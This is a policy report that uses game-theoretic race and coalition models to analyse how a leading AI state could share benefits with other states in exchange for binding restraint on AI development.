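# Strategic benefit-sharing as a way to reach international agreements on AI

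## What strategic benefit-sharing means

Strategic benefit-sharing is a way to reach international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). A state that leads in AI offers other states part of what it gains from the technology, and in return they accept binding commitments on how they develop or control AI. For example, the United States might let an ally's hospitals, laboratories and ministries use AI models that American companies keep off the open market. The models would stay on American servers, so the provider could record what users ask for, refuse some requests and end access at any time. In return, the ally would agree not to train any model above a set size and to let inspectors check its data centres. The ally would get to use technology it could not soon have built, and the United States would have one fewer competitor and one fewer place from which a dangerous model might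 leak.

Justen (2024) gave the idea this form in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an August post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Earlier writers on sharing AI's gains across borders had mostly asked how to cushion job losses and reduce inequality. Justen supports that kind of sharing but also proposes sharing as one half of a trade that leaves every party better off. In the post's example, which is milder than the trade above, allies receive monitored access to unreleased models and in return take steps at home to stop weaponised AI from spreading. A more demanding request, such as asking China to give up its most advanced AI work, might require what Justen calls power-sharing, a transfer large enough to change the balance of power between giver and recipient.

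Justen's precedent is the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that rebuilt Western Europe after the Second World War. It fits only loosely, because the returns Justen lists (stronger alliances, new markets and a calmer region) came to the United States as a result of Europe's recovery. The bargain in this report instead requires a promise to hold back from something, which is harder to get.

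### Which motives belong to the bargain

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit-sharing more widely, as any effort to speed up other countries' access to what AI produces. It identifies three motives behind calls for benefit-sharing. The first is economic growth, because AI's profits and services may reach poor countries late or hardly at all, and automation may undercut the cheap labour on which many of their exports depend. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to build, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms. The third is geopolitical, where a leading state shares benefits to get something it wants from other countries.

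Only the geopolitical motive involves a bargain, and some geopolitical sharing needs no promise in return. Dennis and colleagues mention that the United States gives other governments, including China, its data on objects in orbit. The United States benefits simply because fewer satellites collide. Sharing AI tools for cyber defence could work the same way. Strategic benefit-sharing here means sharing in exchange for a signature on a safety agreement, a slower pace of development, or help in keeping key technology from a rival.

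A recipient's desire for growth and self-determination still affects the terms it will accept. A government that mainly wants growth may gladly take model access or money. One that wants its own AI industry will see the trade differently, because it would have to promise not to develop competing models. Dennis and colleagues warn that such a ban could undermine a recipient's independence. The ban may, however, be the leader's whole reason for offering the deal.

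An offer is also worth only as much as it adds to what the recipient would get anyway. By early 2025, people in most countries could already use the main American chatbots, and users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's free Llama 2 models. A country has little reason to limit its AI programme in exchange for access it already has. The leading country can make its offer more valuable by improving it, or by blocking ordinary trade and then offering an exemption in return for agreement. Dennis and colleagues class the second tactic as coercion, and a recipient that has lost access is likely to see it the same way.

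### Games, payoffs and stable outcomes

Whether an offer changes what a state does depends on what the state expects others to do, and game theory is the mathematics of such choices. A game has players (here, two states), actions they can choose from, and payoffs, which are numbers that show how much each player values each combination of actions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates stability with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Once they are together in either shop, neither gains by leaving alone. Game theorists call a combination of actions a Nash equilibrium, or a stable outcome, when no player can do better by changing only their own action, even if the outcome is bad for everyone.

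In the table below, each state either restrains itself or races to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all economically relevant work. The payoffs come from Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*. The leader's payoff stands first in each cell. (The original table makes sense only if the column player's comes first.)

| | Laggard restrains | Laggard races |
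|---|---|---|
| Leader restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Leader races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the laggard restrains itself, the leader gets 10 from restraint and 2 from racing. If the laggard races, the leader gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. The laggard's payoffs are the same, so each side restrains itself only if it expects the other to. This trust game, also known as a stag hunt, has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both states prefer mutual restraint.

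Each side's best choice depends on q, the probability that the other side restrains itself. Restraint is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, so restraint is better when q exceeds 1/9, about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification, the means by which parties check on each other, could work even if it were far from perfect. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that mutual restraint is worth 10. If it is worth only 3, the required confidence rises to 50%.

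If the payoff for racing alone is 12 instead of 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a state 12 rather than 10 if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 10. Inspections alone cannot solve this, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still does better by racing, so the payoffs have to change. If each state also receives a benefit worth 3 for as long as both hold back, mutual restraint is worth 13, more than the 12 from racing alone, and the game is a trust game again.

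Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes AI. Katzke and Futerman argue for the trust game, because a state that raced alone would risk a pre-emptive attack, loss of control over its own system and an extreme concentration of power at home. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) leave the question open and derive the condition that decides it. In their model, exactly one of two equal states will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. That state receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both states are careful, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If one accelerates, the careful one's chance drops to x, and both lose c because of the added danger.

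Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a state's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, while the danger from accelerating reduces its payoff by c. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, but careful development by both becomes stable if c is larger. For example, if A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20, so an expected loss of 15 does not stop the race, but a loss of 25 makes restraint possible.

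*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely catastrophe must be for the race to be a trust game instead. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, a 10% chance of it is enough. If it would be 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The arithmetic is sound, but leaders act on their own estimates of the danger, and a government that puts it near zero is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

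### Three jobs for an offer

Benefits can change these payoffs in three ways, and an offer that does one of the jobs well may do another badly.

An offer to share benefits can make winning the race less valuable. Roussel and colleagues give a safe winner a payoff of 1 and a safe loser 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all). A believable promise that the winner will share lowers W. In the RAND model, the same promise narrows the gap between A and B. If the winner gives the loser 20 of its 100, A falls to 80, B rises to 40, and the gap shrinks from 80 to 40. The gain from accelerating falls from 20 to 10, so a danger that lowers a state's payoff by 15 is now enough to make restraint stable. Mutual racing also remains stable, because once a rival has accelerated, the danger is present anyway, and a state does better to keep up as long as A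 exceeds B. Sharing therefore makes an agreement possible, but the two sides still need grounds to trust each other.

The effect of benefit-sharing also depends on what the agreement forbids. RAND's careful states go on developing AI, so one of them will come second and will care what second place is worth. In the LessWrong essay, the alternative to racing is a complete halt, which has no loser, so the dividing line does not depend on the loser's payoff. Raising that payoff therefore does not discourage a state from breaking the halt, but limiting what a winner could keep does. If victory were worth half as much, the 10% in the essay's example would fall to about 5%.

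Benefit-sharing can also give states a reason to join an agreement. Dennis and colleagues note that countries with smaller AI sectors may stay out for fear that the rules will hold their own industries back. Model access reserved for members could outweigh that fear, but only if the leading state is willing to exclude non-members. This conflicts with using benefit-sharing to reduce the pressure to race, because a share of the winnings that eases this pressure by going to every state, signatory or not, gives no state a reason to sign.

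Compliance also has to stay worthwhile after the signing. A steady flow of benefits gives states a reason to keep complying, provided that cheating ends it, whereas a lump sum paid at the start does not. In one version of the RAND study's model, states collect returns in every round until AGI arrives. Careful development by both states is stable if a careful state's return per round exceeds a lone racer's by at least (1 − p)/p times the net gain from accelerating, where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. With the original numbers and a loss of 15 from the danger, the net gain is 5, so the premium for careful development has to be about 0.6 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 5 if the chance is 50%. Small regular payments can therefore hold an agreement together while transformative AI, the kind that would change the strategic position of states,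 is far off, but the payments have to be much larger when it is close.

### Who holds the gains

In late 2026, the US and Chinese companies that develop the most advanced models, and the governments that regulate them, hold most of the gains worth bargaining over. Both governments have shown interest in sharing as a tool of foreign policy. China made "shared benefits" a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes a current US government programme that arranges financing for partner countries that adopt American AI.

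Private companies own most of what these governments might offer, including the leading American models and the revenue from them. Justen concedes in a footnote that if the gains stay with firms, the US government may have little more than higher tax receipts to bargain with. The post's more ambitious offers assume that government and developers work closely together.

Any members-only benefit depends on the power to exclude others, and the US government can evidently exclude people from frontier models easily. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic then shut off both models for all customers to be sure it complied,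 according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Two weeks later the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", CNA reported in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

A government can block a sale by issuing an order, but keeping a bargain with another state is harder, because it may require a company to serve that state for years, at a price and on terms that the company did not choose. Dennis and colleagues doubt that firms would volunteer, since giving profits away can conflict with their duties to shareholders. They point out that OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, with the excess going to a non-profit, and by early 2025 was reportedly planning to drop the cap. A government could tax AI profits and send the money abroad, but voters may object, and the record on foreign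 aid is poor: in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income. Before a government can promise a foreign state access to AI or money from it, it needs a contract with the developer, a law that compels the developer to cooperate, or a legislature willing to fund the promise.

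## How sharing lowers the stakes of an AI race

A believable promise to share the benefits of AI makes winning the race matter less, so states have less reason to neglect safety. Researchers can use formal models to estimate how much safer this makes the race, and whether the likely winner would be better off even after sharing.

### The lead divided by enmity

Most later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone. A team receives 1 if it wins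 safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

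With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. If it chose 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning this way would be worth about 0.3 to the laggard, compared with 0.1 for staying behind. The leader therefore reduces its precautions until the laggard would no longer gain by overtaking, and the race ends in disaster three times out of four.

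Enmity, e, equals the winner's advantage, W, unless a disaster is worse than getting nothing. The loser of a safe race receives 1 − W in one notation and 1 − e in the other. If a disaster is worth −C instead of 0, converting the payoffs to Armstrong and colleagues' scale gives an enmity of W/(1 + C). For example, suppose two governments would gain nothing from each other's victory, but a disaster would be four times as bad for them as winning would be good. Their enmity is 1/5, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. Fear of disaster and sharing of benefits both lower enmity, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

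Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. But sharing has a limit in their model, because if the two sides are exactly level (Δ = 0), the winner takes no precautions unless enmity is also 0.

### Pledging the winnings

Under a Windfall Clause, AI developers promise to give away much of any extremely large profits they make. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020, mainly for the sake of fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model and found that it could also make the race safer.

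In their version, the winner donates a share τ of the prize to causes that the firms have agreed on. Firms value a donated dollar somewhat less than a dollar they keep, and e′ measures how much less, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). A safe victory is now worth 1 − τe′ to the winner. The loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) from the part that the winner keeps and τ(1 − e′) from the donation, because it values the causes too. The donation changes the firms' behaviour as much as multiplying enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τe′) would.

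Suppose the firms in the earlier race, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, pledge half the prize to causes for which e′ is 0.2. The factor is 0.5/0.9, so enmity falls to 0.44 and the winner's safety level rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.405, even though it gives away half the prize, because it is much more likely to have a prize at all. The loser's payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.225.

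A larger pledge does better still, up to 79%, which by Bova and colleagues' formula is the smallest pledge that makes this race completely safe. That pledge leaves the winner with 0.84, and a larger one only costs the winner money. Bova and colleagues also found that a dangerous race makes firms less particular about where the money goes. When the firms know each other's capabilities, some clause benefits them all as long as e′ is no more than 1/(1 + s), where s is the safety level without a clause. Here the limit is 0.8, so firms would gain from pledging money even to causes they largely disliked.

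How much firms need to pledge depends on when they sign. If they sign before anyone knows who is ahead, they might turn out to be evenly matched, so only a pledge to share the entire windfall guarantees complete safety. Once the lead is known, a smaller pledge can be enough. Bova and colleagues found that firms that had signed early would usually prefer keeping the clause to having none, though the likely winner would want to weaken it.

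### When the competitors are states

Bova and colleagues' results depend on the winner and loser both caring about the causes that receive the money. In their example, each values a donated dollar at 80 cents, so its combined value to them is 160 cents. Rival governments may agree on a few such causes, perhaps disease control, but each is more likely to ask for benefits for its own people. The nearest equivalent to such benefits is a direct transfer, in which the winner gives the loser a share t of the prize.

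Bova and colleagues do not model that case, but the laggard's choice between overtaking and staying behind works the same way. A safe victory is worth 1 − t and a safe defeat is worth 1 − e + t, so the safety level is (1 − t)Δ/(e − 2t). The table compares such a transfer with the pledges, again for a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8.

| | Winner's safety level | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
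|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Half the prize to agreed causes | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 79% of the prize to agreed causes | 1 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| A third of the prize to the loser | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

In the model, giving the rival a third of the prize more than doubles the winner's expected payoff. So the likely winner has a selfish reason to offer a share, provided the rival believes the offer and both sides' view of the danger matches the model.

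The bigger difficulty is that states compete for more than money. A government that fears domination by a better-armed rival will still fear it after receiving a share of the rival's revenue. If that fear accounted for 0.5 of the enmity of 0.8, sharing the commercial gains could lower enmity to 0.5 at best. The safety level could then rise from 0.25 to at most 0.4, unless the leader also shared power or offered security guarantees.

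*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes this concern to its extreme by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures rivalry. If states cared only about security in this sense, any benefit that made the recipient more capable would hurt the giver, even if it were free to copy, and a benefit that added no capability would be worthless to the recipient. Real governments also want growth, health and re-election, so they have something to trade. But the more a government cares about its capability relative to its rival's, the fewer offers will both persuade it and be acceptable to its rival.

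### How much a small lead decides

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the competitor with the higher score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead gives each state a probability of winning, which depends on its performance (capability minus safety) and on the race's decisiveness, m. A state whose performance is 0.1 better than its rival's wins 73% of the time when m is 10, but only 52% of the time when m is 1. As m grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100%, as Armstrong and colleagues assume.

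States are tempted to drop precautions in a decisive race because a little extra speed changes the likely winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that greater enmity also makes states less careful. When m is very low, even bitter rivals take full precautions, so sharing cannot make them more careful.

Their main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. Its spending on the project reached 0.4% of national income by 1944, and it went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, still worried that the explosion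 might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the theory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of decisiveness, because the war was also growing more desperate in those years.

Enmity also affects whether openness is safe. Rivals can relax if they learn that they are far apart, but may abandon precautions if they learn that they are close. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safer keeping their capabilities private when enmity is at its highest, while public knowledge can be safer when enmity is lower. Inspections under an agreement may reveal that the race is close, which is less dangerous if the winner's advantage has already been reduced.

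### Four strategic worlds

In the models so far, states can choose any level of caution. Roussel and colleagues give each state two options, to pause or to race, which is closer to the choice of whether to sign a moratorium. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and a state that races has a level of 0.85, meaning a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. As before, if the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. If control over superintelligence is lost, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1.

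Their main results are thresholds of C above which a state prefers to pause. Each state has one threshold if its rival pauses and a higher one if its rival races. Depending on where C falls, the states are in one of four "worlds". In Preemption, mutual racing is the only stable outcome. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in the game that Katzke and Futerman describe. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses out of caution, and the laggard races to overtake it.

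The threshold for pausing alongside a pausing rival is

C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × Q − 1.

Here s is the safety level of a racing state, and Q is the rival's chance of winning if both states do the same thing. B is (1 − s)/σ, where σ stands for uncertainty, and it measures how much speed a state gains by dropping precautions. The first part of the formula grows with W because racing is worth more when winning matters more. The final 1 is there because a catastrophe also costs the racing state the victory it would otherwise have had. If the rival is racing, the threshold becomes

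C = sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × Q − 1.

Roussel and colleagues plot these thresholds but do not work through a case of benefit-sharing. The numbers below come from applying their formulas with s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1. In these calculations, sharing raises the loser's payoff from 0 to 0.3 without reducing the winner's payoff, so W falls from 1 to 0.7.

| Cost of lost control above which a state pauses | W = 1 | W = 0.7 |
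|---|---|---|
| Equal states, if the rival pauses | 1.59 | 0.81 |
| Equal states, if the rival races | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Leader ahead by 0.1, if the laggard pauses | 0.39 | 0 |
| Laggard behind by 0.1, if the leader pauses | 2.79 | 1.65 |

Suppose two equal states both rate the harm from losing control at 1.2. Without sharing, they are in Preemption. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.55, compared with 0.50 from a mutual pause. With sharing, they are in Trust. A mutual pause is then worth 0.65 and racing alone 0.60, so neither state wants to break the pause. But a state that expects the other to race still does better by racing too, since 1.2 is far below the threshold of 5.9.

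The larger the offer, the less assurance the two governments need from each other. At W = 0.7, each state must be at least 73% sure that the other will pause. If the loser's payoff rises further, to 0.6, the required confidence falls to 25%, and once W is below about 0.22, each state pauses whatever it expects the other to do. Generous sharing can therefore replace some verification, but removing the need for trust entirely would require a nearly equal split.

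When one side is ahead, the laggard has more to gain by breaking a pause. A laggard that trails by 0.1 has a 27% chance of winning if both pause and a 62% chance if it races alone, while racing alone raises the leader's chance only from 73% to 92%. A promise to share from the leader alone may be enough to keep the laggard from breaking the pause, because the laggard's threshold depends on what it would receive if it lost. If both sides put the cost of lost control at 2, the leader's promise lowers the laggard's threshold from 2.79 to 1.65, and a mutual pause becomes stable without any promise from the laggard.

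A clear lead can remove the need for trust. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 pauses whatever the laggard does, as long as it puts the cost above 1.35. The laggard races against a pausing leader unless it puts the cost above 3.56, and sharing lowers that threshold to 2.19. At a cost of 2.5, the offer to share therefore moves the two states from Subversion, where only the leader pauses, to Safe Harmony, where both do.

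Uncertainty has an effect of similar size. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the first threshold for equal states from 1.59 to 0.76 even if W stays at 1, and lowers the second from 8.9 to 2.2. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how unpredictable the winner is, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. σ therefore plays the opposite role to Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness. If the route to superintelligence became clear and small leads mattered more, σ would fall, and governments would have to share more to get the same restraint.

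### What it costs the winner

A state can share some benefits while giving up very little. If it has used AI to design a vaccine, it can let others copy the design and still have it. Money, computing time and scarce chips are different, because the winner gives up whatever the loser receives. Such a transfer narrows the gap between winning and losing by twice its size. If the winner hands over 0.15 of a prize of 1, it keeps 0.85, and the gap falls from 1 to 0.7.

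This is the same gap as in the table, but the result is slightly weaker. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, the threshold for two equal states when the rival pauses is 2.59 times the gap, minus the value of a safe win. A free benefit of 0.3 lowers the threshold to 0.81, and a transfer of 0.15 lowers it to 0.96. The transfer lowers it less because it shrinks the prize, so a racing state has less to lose in a catastrophe. But a transfer lowers the threshold more than a free benefit that gives the loser the same amount, since a free benefit of 0.15 would lower it only to 1.20.

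In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, the first to develop AGI keeps its advantage even after a catastrophe. Only the gap between first and second place then matters, so a free benefit and a transfer work equally well if they leave the same gap. Which model fits better depends on whether the catastrophe would destroy the winner's advantage. Human extinction would, but a severe, limited accident might not.

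Offering to share can benefit the leader. Suppose again that the leader is ahead by 0.1, and that both states put the harm from lost control at 2 and W at 1. Without an offer they race, and the leader can expect 0.32 and the laggard −0.07. If each promises to give the other 0.15 after a safe win, the laggard's threshold falls to 1.80, and a mutual pause becomes stable. The leader can then expect 0.66 and the laggard 0.34. The leader gains far more from avoiding the race than it gives up by sharing, but only if the laggard keeps its side of the bargain.

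### Where the assumptions matter

All of these results assume that somebody will eventually win safely. Even Roussel and colleagues' moratorium is a careful route to superintelligence, because the two pausing states still end up as winner and loser. A lasting ban has no loser to compensate, and offering to share the winnings might even do harm by making defeat less frightening to a state that is thinking of breaking the ban. For the equal states that put the harm from losing control at 1.2, the same offer raises the expected payoff of a mutual race from 0.25 to 0.37. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe in its model, but points out that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Allowing for this preference could make breaking an agreement more tempting, especially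 when the risk of catastrophe is low.

It also matters whether the race has already begun. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. ask what states would choose if they could still decide together to hold back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from a race in which each state expects the other to deploy AGI as soon as it can. The state that deploys first pays a cost I. If the AGI is safe, that state receives a share 1 − S of the AGI's value, V, and the follower receives the share S. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses D, whoever caused it. Because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same for leader and follower, it doesn't affect which position is better, and a state should deploy first as soon as (1 − 2S)πV exceeds I, where π is the chance that the AGI is safe.

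Suppose π is 0.85, I is 1 and D is 10. Without sharing, a state deploys once AGI is worth 1.18. Counting both states' losses, deployment does more good than harm only if AGI is worth at least 4.71. Between those values, both states rush to deploy even though this leaves them worse off on average, and a larger D widens the range without slowing either of them down. Sharing slows them down by raising the value at which a state deploys. By Tan's formula, S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), a follower's share of 37.5% raises it to 4.71. If D were 100, the share would have to be 48%, and it approaches one half as D grows.

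If Tan is right, warnings about catastrophe cannot stop a race that is under way, and only changing the rewards or penalties can. This conclusion assumes that a state's decision to wait does not affect when its rival deploys or how likely disaster is. If waiting would lead the rival to wait as well, or would give both sides time to make their systems safer, fear of catastrophe is again a reason to wait. Governments in late 2026 are somewhere between these two cases. They are already racing, but neither side has a finished system to deploy, and each still has time to respond to the other.

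Most of the models also assume that governments agree about the danger, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose that two equal states put the harm from lost control at 3 and 1. Without sharing, the less worried state races because 1 is below its threshold of 1.59, and the other races in response. If sharing lowers W to 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.81 and a mutual pause becomes stable, even though neither government has changed its mind. Sharing can thus reduce the need to persuade governments of the danger.

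Sharing can do little to make a government wait if it believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. In Tan's model, this belief raises the value of going first by D times the perceived difference in safety. If D is 10, a difference of ten percentage points adds 1, which cancels the entire cost of deployment, and even an equal split of the winnings would not persuade that government to wait. Helping the rival make its AI safer would address the belief directly.

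Governments may also disagree about how much a state gains from coming first. Abraham and colleagues combine the gains from developing AGI with the gains from spreading and using it, and they cite evidence that the United States may care more about development and China more about spread and use. If so, China's winner's advantage may be smaller than the American one, and good access to American systems could make up for much of what China would lose by coming second. Abraham and colleagues also note that a laggard may benefit by copying what worked for the leader. If copying already made second place comfortable, sharing would do less to lower the stakes.

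The laggard must also believe the promise, and a winner with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to keep it. If the laggard thinks the winner has a 50% chance of sharing, the free benefit of 0.3 counts for only 0.15, and the threshold for equal states falls only to 1.20 instead of 0.81. States that meet repeatedly can punish broken promises, but most of these models allow only one decision. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate during a race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

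The models also mostly end at the first success, whereas a real loser might go on to build its own system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also affect the outcome, they found that the race became more dangerous the more those precautions mattered. An offer good enough to persuade the loser to use the winner's system instead would remove this second risk of disaster, a benefit that the calculations above leave out.

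With more competitors, sharing is more necessary but requires the winner to give up more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if enmity is 0.8 and each team's capability is public and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 79% with two teams and 90% with five. Lowering enmity to 0.5 reduces these figures to 67% and 83%, so the same reduction in enmity lowers the risk less when there are more teams. A winner who transfers 0.1 to a single rival narrows the gap between them by 0.2. Transferring 0.1 to each of four rivals takes 0.4 from the winner but narrows the gap with each by only 0.5.

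## Why states join an agreement or stay outside

When only two states race, each knows that an agreement ends if it walks away. With ten states, each may expect the other nine to carry on without it. If their restraint makes a global catastrophe less likely, it protects the tenth state even if that state hasn't signed. Economists call this free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to provide it. They have mostly studied it in environmental treaties, but the same reasoning applies to any agreement whose main benefit is safety for everyone.

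In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett argues that international cooperation is difficult because states are sovereign. No world authority can make a state sign a treaty or keep to it, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning each party prefers to keep it given how the others would respond if it didn't. Two states can often achieve this by each threatening to stop cooperating if the other cheats. With three or more, Barrett argues, the threat may fail because carrying it out would also hurt the punishers, who would rather renegotiate.

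### Two tests of stability

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) and *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) use two tests that economists had devised for price-fixing cartels to work out how many states would sign an environmental agreement. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. If P(n) is a member's payoff when n states belong, and Q(n) is an outsider's, the tests are P(n) ≥ Q(n − 1) and Q(n) ≥ P(n + 1).

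Suppose ten identical states could each give up a dangerous kind of AI development. A state that gives it up loses 3.5 but makes all ten safer, which is worth 1 to each. No state would do this alone, because it would lose 3.5 and gain only 1. Members of a coalition do what is best for them as a group. A coalition of three would still not give it up, because each member would gain 3 and lose 3.5, but a coalition of four or more would, because each member would gain at least 4.

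| States restraining | A member gets | If it left, it would get | An outsider gets | If it joined, it would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 8 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | – | – |

A coalition of four is the only one that both restrains itself and is stable. If one member left, the other three would stop restraining themselves too, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. In any larger coalition, a member gains 2.5 by leaving, because it saves 3.5 and loses only the 1 it got from its own restraint. Six states therefore stay outside and get 4 each, although all ten would get 6.5 each if they all took part.

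Each state would also much rather be one of the six outsiders than one of the four members. In a later review, *International Environmental Agreements* (1997), Carraro and Siniscalco compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The tests do not determine which four states sign, and all ten may wait for others to go first.

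Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, report that in models of these agreements, typically only two or three countries join without extra incentives. In a common version of the model, no more than four join, however many countries there are. Coalitions can be larger when countries differ, but one study they review found that the extra members contributed little. Likewise, a hundred governments could sign an AI treaty while having no advanced AI to give up. But a coalition of two or three might be nearly enough for AI if it included the United States and China, at least until other countries caught up.

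These results also assume that a state considering leaving expects everyone else to stay. If it expected its departure to end the whole agreement, it would compare the 6.5 it gets by staying with 0, and all ten would remain. Grabisch and colleagues describe an intermediate case where states think several steps ahead. In the example, a coalition of eight would then be stable. If one of the eight left, others would follow until only four remained, and the first to leave would end up with 4 instead of 4.5. A government that expects others to follow it out of an AI agreement therefore has more reason to stay.

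### Paying others to join

The four members could pay a fifth state to join. Joining would lower the fifth state's payoff by 2.5, from 4 to 1.5, but its restraint would be worth 4 to the existing members combined. If they split a side payment of 2.5 equally, each would end up with 0.875, more than the 0.5 it had before. But any of the original four could then leave and get 4, because the remaining four states would still find restraint worthwhile.

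Side payments can't keep all five members in the coalition, because they redistribute its gains without adding to them. The members have 7.5 between them, but each needs at least 4 to prefer staying, or 20 in total.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) found that side payments can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, if some members commit to cooperating. In the example, suppose four states bind themselves to restraint whatever happens. They can then pay the other six 2.5 each, which costs each committed state 3.75. All ten show restraint, and the four get 2.75 each, compared with 0.5. In *Modesty pays*, Finus (2004) objects that this result follows almost trivially from the assumption of commitment, and that states bound in advance do not fit the idea of a self-enforcing agreement.

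The objection is weaker when one state has much more at stake than the rest. Suppose each state's restraint is worth 5 to the AI leader but only 1 to any other state. The leader would restrain itself without a treaty, since 5 is more than the 3.5 it would give up, and it would gain 5 from every state that it paid 2.5 to join. It would also keep paying, because the other states would abandon their restraint if the payments stopped.

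Sælen's *Side-payments* tested a similar idea for climate policy, using numerical simulations based on real countries' emissions, incomes and vulnerability. In the simulations, one or two large emitters could start a club that grew to cover a substantial share of global emissions if the benefits of cutting emissions were at least about three times the cost. The payments ranged from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Clubs grew larger when new members helped pay those who joined later. Large differences between countries made this possible, and AI capability is also very unevenly spread.

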